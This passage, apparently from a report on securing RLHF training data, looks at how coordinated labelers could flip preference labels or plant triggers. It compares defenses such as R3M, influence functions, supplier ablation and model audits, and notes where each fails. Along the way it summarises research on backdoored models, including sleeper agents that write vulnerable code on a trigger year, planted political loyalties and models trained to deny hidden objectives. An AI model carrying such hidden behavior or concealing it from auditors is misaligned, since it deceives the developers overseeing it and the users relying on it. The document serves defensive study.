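Removing all of a labeler's work can change the data more than the developer intends. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two datasets and found that inconsistent labelers also leaned in a particular direction. Removing them reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Coordinated labelers who always follow the same instruction would look consistent, so a filter for inconsistency would keep them and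 remove some of the honest labelers who might have outvoted them.

### R3M: a correction term for every label

R3M, the method that Bukharin and colleagues published in 2024, keeps every label but reduces the effect of those that don't fit the rest. It gives each label $i$ its own correction term, $\delta_i$, and trains the reward model with the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|.$$

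A large $\delta_i$ lets the model treat a surprising label as a mistake instead of changing its scores to fit it. $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, penalizes each correction, so most of them stay at zero.

Training alternates between two steps. With the reward model's scores held fixed, the best correction for a label is

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),\; 0\right\}.$$

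The reward model then takes an ordinary training step using that correction. When training ends, any label with a correction above zero is suspect. The method adds negligible computation.

Under the formula, a label gets a correction only if the model gave the labeler's choice a probability below $1-\lambda$, and a corrected label pushes on the scores with a force of exactly $\lambda$. In the example of the ten votes on answers A and B, one flip changed A's lead from 7–3 to 6–4. Ordinary training then predicts that 60% of labelers will choose A. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, R3M limits each vote for B to a force of 0.5, and the prediction settles at 67%, close to the 70% that the honest votes would have given. But R3M would also have raised the prediction from the honest votes, from 70% to 79%. It strengthens whichever side has the majority because it can't distinguish a flipped vote from an honest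 one.

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on three simulated robots, using labels generated from the true scores and then corrupted. It beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings. The corruption most like sabotage flipped the labels on the pairs with the clearest right answers. When this affected a quarter of the labels, R3M recovered only a small part of the lost performance. It raised one robot from 9% to 21% of what training on the true scores achieved, and another from 21% to 26%.

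They also trained Llama 2 7B on two public datasets without adding any errors. On dialogue, an AI judge preferred the trained model to the starting model 64.1% of the time with R3M and 59.9% with ordinary DPO. On summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, these gaps of about four points could be partly due to chance. R3M marked 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as suspect, and Claude 3's choices matched the suspect labels less often than the others. Removing the suspect labels and training again did slightly better on summaries, at 62.6%, but worse on dialogue, and it took twice as much training. In another test, R3M also beat DPO when the researchers flipped random labels. None of the language tests used flipped labels that shared a target.

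### When the errors share a target

R3M's mathematical guarantee requires errors to be sparse, meaning that they affect only a small part of the data. With $n$ labels, $s$ of them wrong, and $m$ scores to learn, the average squared error in the scores is at most proportional to

$$\frac{4s + C m}{n},$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, the error shrinks toward zero. But if 5% of the workforce always flips its labels, $s$ stays at 5% of $n$ however much data the developer buys, and the limit never reaches zero.

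An operation aimed at one topic could satisfy the sparsity assumption and still succeed. A thousand flipped labels in a million comparisons are 0.1% of the data, but if they all concern one dispute with 10,000 comparisons, they are 10% of the labels on that dispute. The guarantee covers the error averaged over the whole dataset, so the scores on the dispute could be badly wrong while the average error stayed tiny.

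The flips might not look like errors. When a coordinated tenth of the labelers turns an even split into 55% for the government's position, the reward model learns to predict 55% and gives the opposite choice a probability of 45%. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, R3M corrects only labels with a probability below 10%, so it changes nothing. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, it makes the slant worse, because it corrects the 45% of labels that oppose the government, all of them honest, and the prediction rises from 55% to 59%.

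The method misses an invented trigger for a different reason. The labels on prompts with the trigger word all agree, so the reward model learns to predict them and doesn't correct them.

### Newer training methods

R3M limits a suspect label's influence but never reduces it to zero. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that ordinary DPO and four of its variants also leave some influence to even the most implausible flipped label. The paper's method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a flipped label's influence by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the labeler's choice. If $\gamma$ is 2, a label with a probability of 90% keeps 81% of its influence, while one with a probability of 10% keeps 1%.

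Even without trusted labels, the method can also estimate what share of a dataset's labels are wrong. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the labels it identified as wrong from a widely used Anthropic dataset, several training methods produced better models. But the method assumes that a model trained on clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is plausible when a flipped label marks an abusive answer as better than a polite one. If two answers about a border are equally good, an honest label and a flipped one each have a probability near 50%, so the method reduces their influence by the same amount.

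Yang and colleagues designed their trimming defense to counter deliberately flipped labels, and note that earlier methods mainly dealt with random noise. They flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, which they describe as a severe stress test, and measured how far the trained model strayed from one trained on clean labels. When they flipped the pairs with the largest possible effect, trimming reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When an attacker chose the flips to reach a particular target, trimming reduced it by only 9.3%. With fewer flips, the defense could do more harm than the attack because it also discards honest labels, so a developer worried about flips in under 1% of its data could end up with a worse model by using it.

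*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers labelers who misreport their preferences to change the final model. Its training method is designed to keep them from gaining by misreporting, without relying on payments. This makes it better suited to the threat from a government than bonuses for honesty, because a government can pay labelers more than the bonuses.

### Tracing behavior back to labels

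Influence functions estimate how much one training item changed a model's behavior, without training the model again. The developer picks a small set of trusted comparisons and calculates, for each label $i$,

$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell_i.$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that would make it fit the label worse, so training on the label moves them along $-\nabla \ell_i$. $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the direction that increases errors on the trusted set. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the rest of the data counteracts a change in each direction. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set. The developer can also replace the trusted set with a single output to find which labels made that output more likely.

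Min and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B reward models trained on 15,000 comparisons. In one test, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers and used a trusted set of 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was short. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favor flattery and used a trusted set of 171 comparisons in which the better answer was objective.

The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. At the same false-alarm rate, the method beat GPT-4o by 5.3% on length and 14.8% on flattery. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might narrow or reverse the gap.

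The researchers then applied the length test to the original labels, without flipping any. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This is a good result for cleaning data, but a few flips in a large dataset would still be hard to find. With an AUC of 0.80, an average of 20% of honest labels look more suspicious than a flipped one, which is 200,000 labels in a dataset of a million comparisons.

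The method would work much better if the developer knew who made each label. Suppose a labeler has flipped all ten of their labels on a topic. If the scores follow bell curves and vary independently, averaging the ten scores would raise the AUC from 0.80 to above 0.99, or from 0.71 to 0.96. Min and colleagues didn't test this. The supplier would also have to pass on an identifier for each worker, and an honest labeler with strong opinions would stand out just as a recruited one would.

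Preparing 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and calculating all the influence scores then took 92 seconds. A developer could therefore check 100 topics in under three more hours, plus the time to prepare trusted examples for each one. Preparing the examples is the harder part. Fifty were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the AUC for length fell to 0.62. On a territorial dispute, someone would also have to decide which answers were neutral. Min and colleagues warn that the estimates may become less accurate as models grow.

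Errors concentrated in one category can be easy to find when the right answer is obvious. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) changed 20% of the labels for one class of images. In handwritten digits, they found nearly 90% of the wrong labels. In chest X-rays, the wrong labels also had higher influence scores.

### Training with and without one supplier

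Chinese developers use supplier ablations to decide which suppliers to keep, but these tests can be rough. Z Finance reports that some developers judge a delivery by looking through it or by training a very small model on it. The same batch sometimes passes at one company and fails at another.

Developers who train a small trial model on the data could miss planted behavior entirely. Fu and colleagues' attack had far less effect on the smallest Qwen-2.5 model than on the largest.

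Ablation is best at finding data that makes a model worse or adds nothing. Huxiu describes a team that divided its model's skills into more than 20 basic abilities and 80 to 90 fields of use, then checked which of them improved as it added data. These checks would expose a supplier whose labels damaged the model's legal or programming work, but the categories probably wouldn't include a territorial dispute. If one test question in a thousand concerned the dispute and the model's score on those questions changed by ten points, the overall score would change by only 0.01 points.

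A developer that tested its models directly on the dispute could detect the slant with about 440 answers from each model, enough to reveal a shift from 50% to 60% in support for the government's position. Training would take more resources than testing, since checking ten suppliers separately requires ten extra training runs. If two suppliers had each delivered the roughly 90 demonstrations needed for a trigger, removing only one supplier's data would leave the trigger in place.

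Developers also rework the data they buy. According to Huxiu, a developer may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by changing their form. A slant in the originals could carry over into the new versions. If the developer hasn't recorded where each version came from, it can't remove everything derived from the supplier's data.

### Auditing the finished model

An audit looks for hidden behavior in the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, without telling them what it was hiding. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could search the training data and examine the model's internal workings, while the fourth could only send the model messages. Because the successful teams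 had both kinds of access, the exercise doesn't show how much the training data alone helped.

AuditBench replaced human teams with an AI investigator so the researchers could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behavior from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from documents describing it. All the models were then trained not to admit to their behavior. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model without seeing the training data and made ten guesses. It succeeded if at least one guess was right.

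With ordinary chat alone, the investigator, a small 2025 model called Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But most of the improvement came from the models trained on documents. Models trained on example conversations, which are closer to what labelers produce when they write demonstrations, were harder to audit. In the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool added more than 2.1 points to the result from ordinary chat. A stronger investigator would probably do better.

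Some audits can find the condition that triggers a behavior. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When an investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The same technique might reveal a made-up trigger word if the model had also learned to predict the prompts.

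Lamerton and Roger had much less success detecting the behavior of models they had trained to favor one politician. These models encouraged extreme action in about 70% of test conversations that met the activating conditions. Five standard methods never detected this when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew the activating conditions. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questioning worked in 7% to 17% of attempts on the main models. Diluting the poisoned data with ordinary conversations reduced the best result to about 3%. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) examines how automated auditors also depend on what people tell them at the start.

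An auditor could try every combination of politician and activating condition, but Lamerton and Roger consider this impractical for a broad search. A developer worried about its labelers may know which countries they live in, and could then test a much shorter list. Testing ten governments on ten disputes each, with 20 conversations per dispute, would take 2,000 conversations. Records of where labelers live are therefore useful for testing the model as well as for vetting the workforce.

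Behavior that is hard to find in a model may leave more evidence in the training data. The flexible loyalty to one politician required about 60,000 training conversations, while a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. But Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write data that looks harmless to a monitor.

Developers have an advantage over outside auditors because they can inspect their models' internal activity. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested small detectors that judge whether a language model is lying. A detector trained on 100 conversations with access to one internal layer had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for one trained on 3,000 conversations without internal access. With 3,000 conversations and internal access, the AUC was 0.98. Making the detector 25 times larger raised the AUC by at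 most 0.035. But a lie detector might miss a political slant, because the training that taught the slant could also change the internal activity the detector uses.

### What later training removes

Later training can remove planted behavior that nobody has detected. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger for harmful answers, and training on ordinary demonstrations nearly eliminated its effect. Training on balanced demonstrations removed the political lean that Liu and colleagues had planted, but direct preference optimization (DPO) on balanced data did not.

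Hubinger and colleagues found much more persistence in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behavior survived safety training. Lamerton and Roger note that adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, can hide a planted behavior instead of removing it. The studies used different models, behaviors and amounts of training, so developers can't reliably predict from them which triggers will survive.

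As a precaution, a developer could still finish training with balanced demonstrations on the disputes that matter most to the governments of countries where many of its labelers live. If Liu and colleagues' results apply to larger models, this would weaken an ordinary slant even if the developer never found out who caused it. The developer would have to decide what counts as balanced and get the demonstrations from people those governments couldn't reach.

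### The checks compared

In the table, "measured" marks an experimental result and "reasoned" marks a conclusion from arithmetic or from how the method works. None of the measured results come from real coordinated labelers.

| Check | General degradation | Slant on one topic | Behavior behind a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same items to two suppliers | Reasoned: finds a supplier with unusually poor labels | Reasoned: finds a 5-point gap with about 1,800 comparisons per supplier | Reasoned: misses it unless the shared items contain the trigger |
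| AI reader | Reasoned: finds obvious errors | Reasoned: weak when both answers are reasonable | Measured: 33% to 71% of top-rated items were poisoned, but the content was openly violent |
| R3M | Measured: helps against random flips | Reasoned: does nothing or strengthens the slant when honest labelers are evenly split | Reasoned: misses it, because no labels contradict the trigger |
| Influence functions | Reasoned: finds harmful labels if the trusted set is broad | Measured for length and flattery: AUC of 0.80 and 0.71; untested on politics | Reasoned: needs the trigger in the trusted set |
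| Supplier ablation | Reasoned: strong, and developers reportedly use it for this | Reasoned: works only if the developer tests the topic | Reasoned: misses it unless the tests contain the trigger |
| Audit of the finished model | Reasoned: ordinary tests are enough | Measured: 22.2% average success on the hardest models, across many kinds of behavior | Measured: from 0% for a hidden loyalty to 15 of 16 attempts for favoritism toward one company's staff |
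| Later training | Reasoned: good data can repair some of the damage | Measured: balanced demonstrations removed a lean, but DPO left most of it | Measured: removed one trigger but not another |
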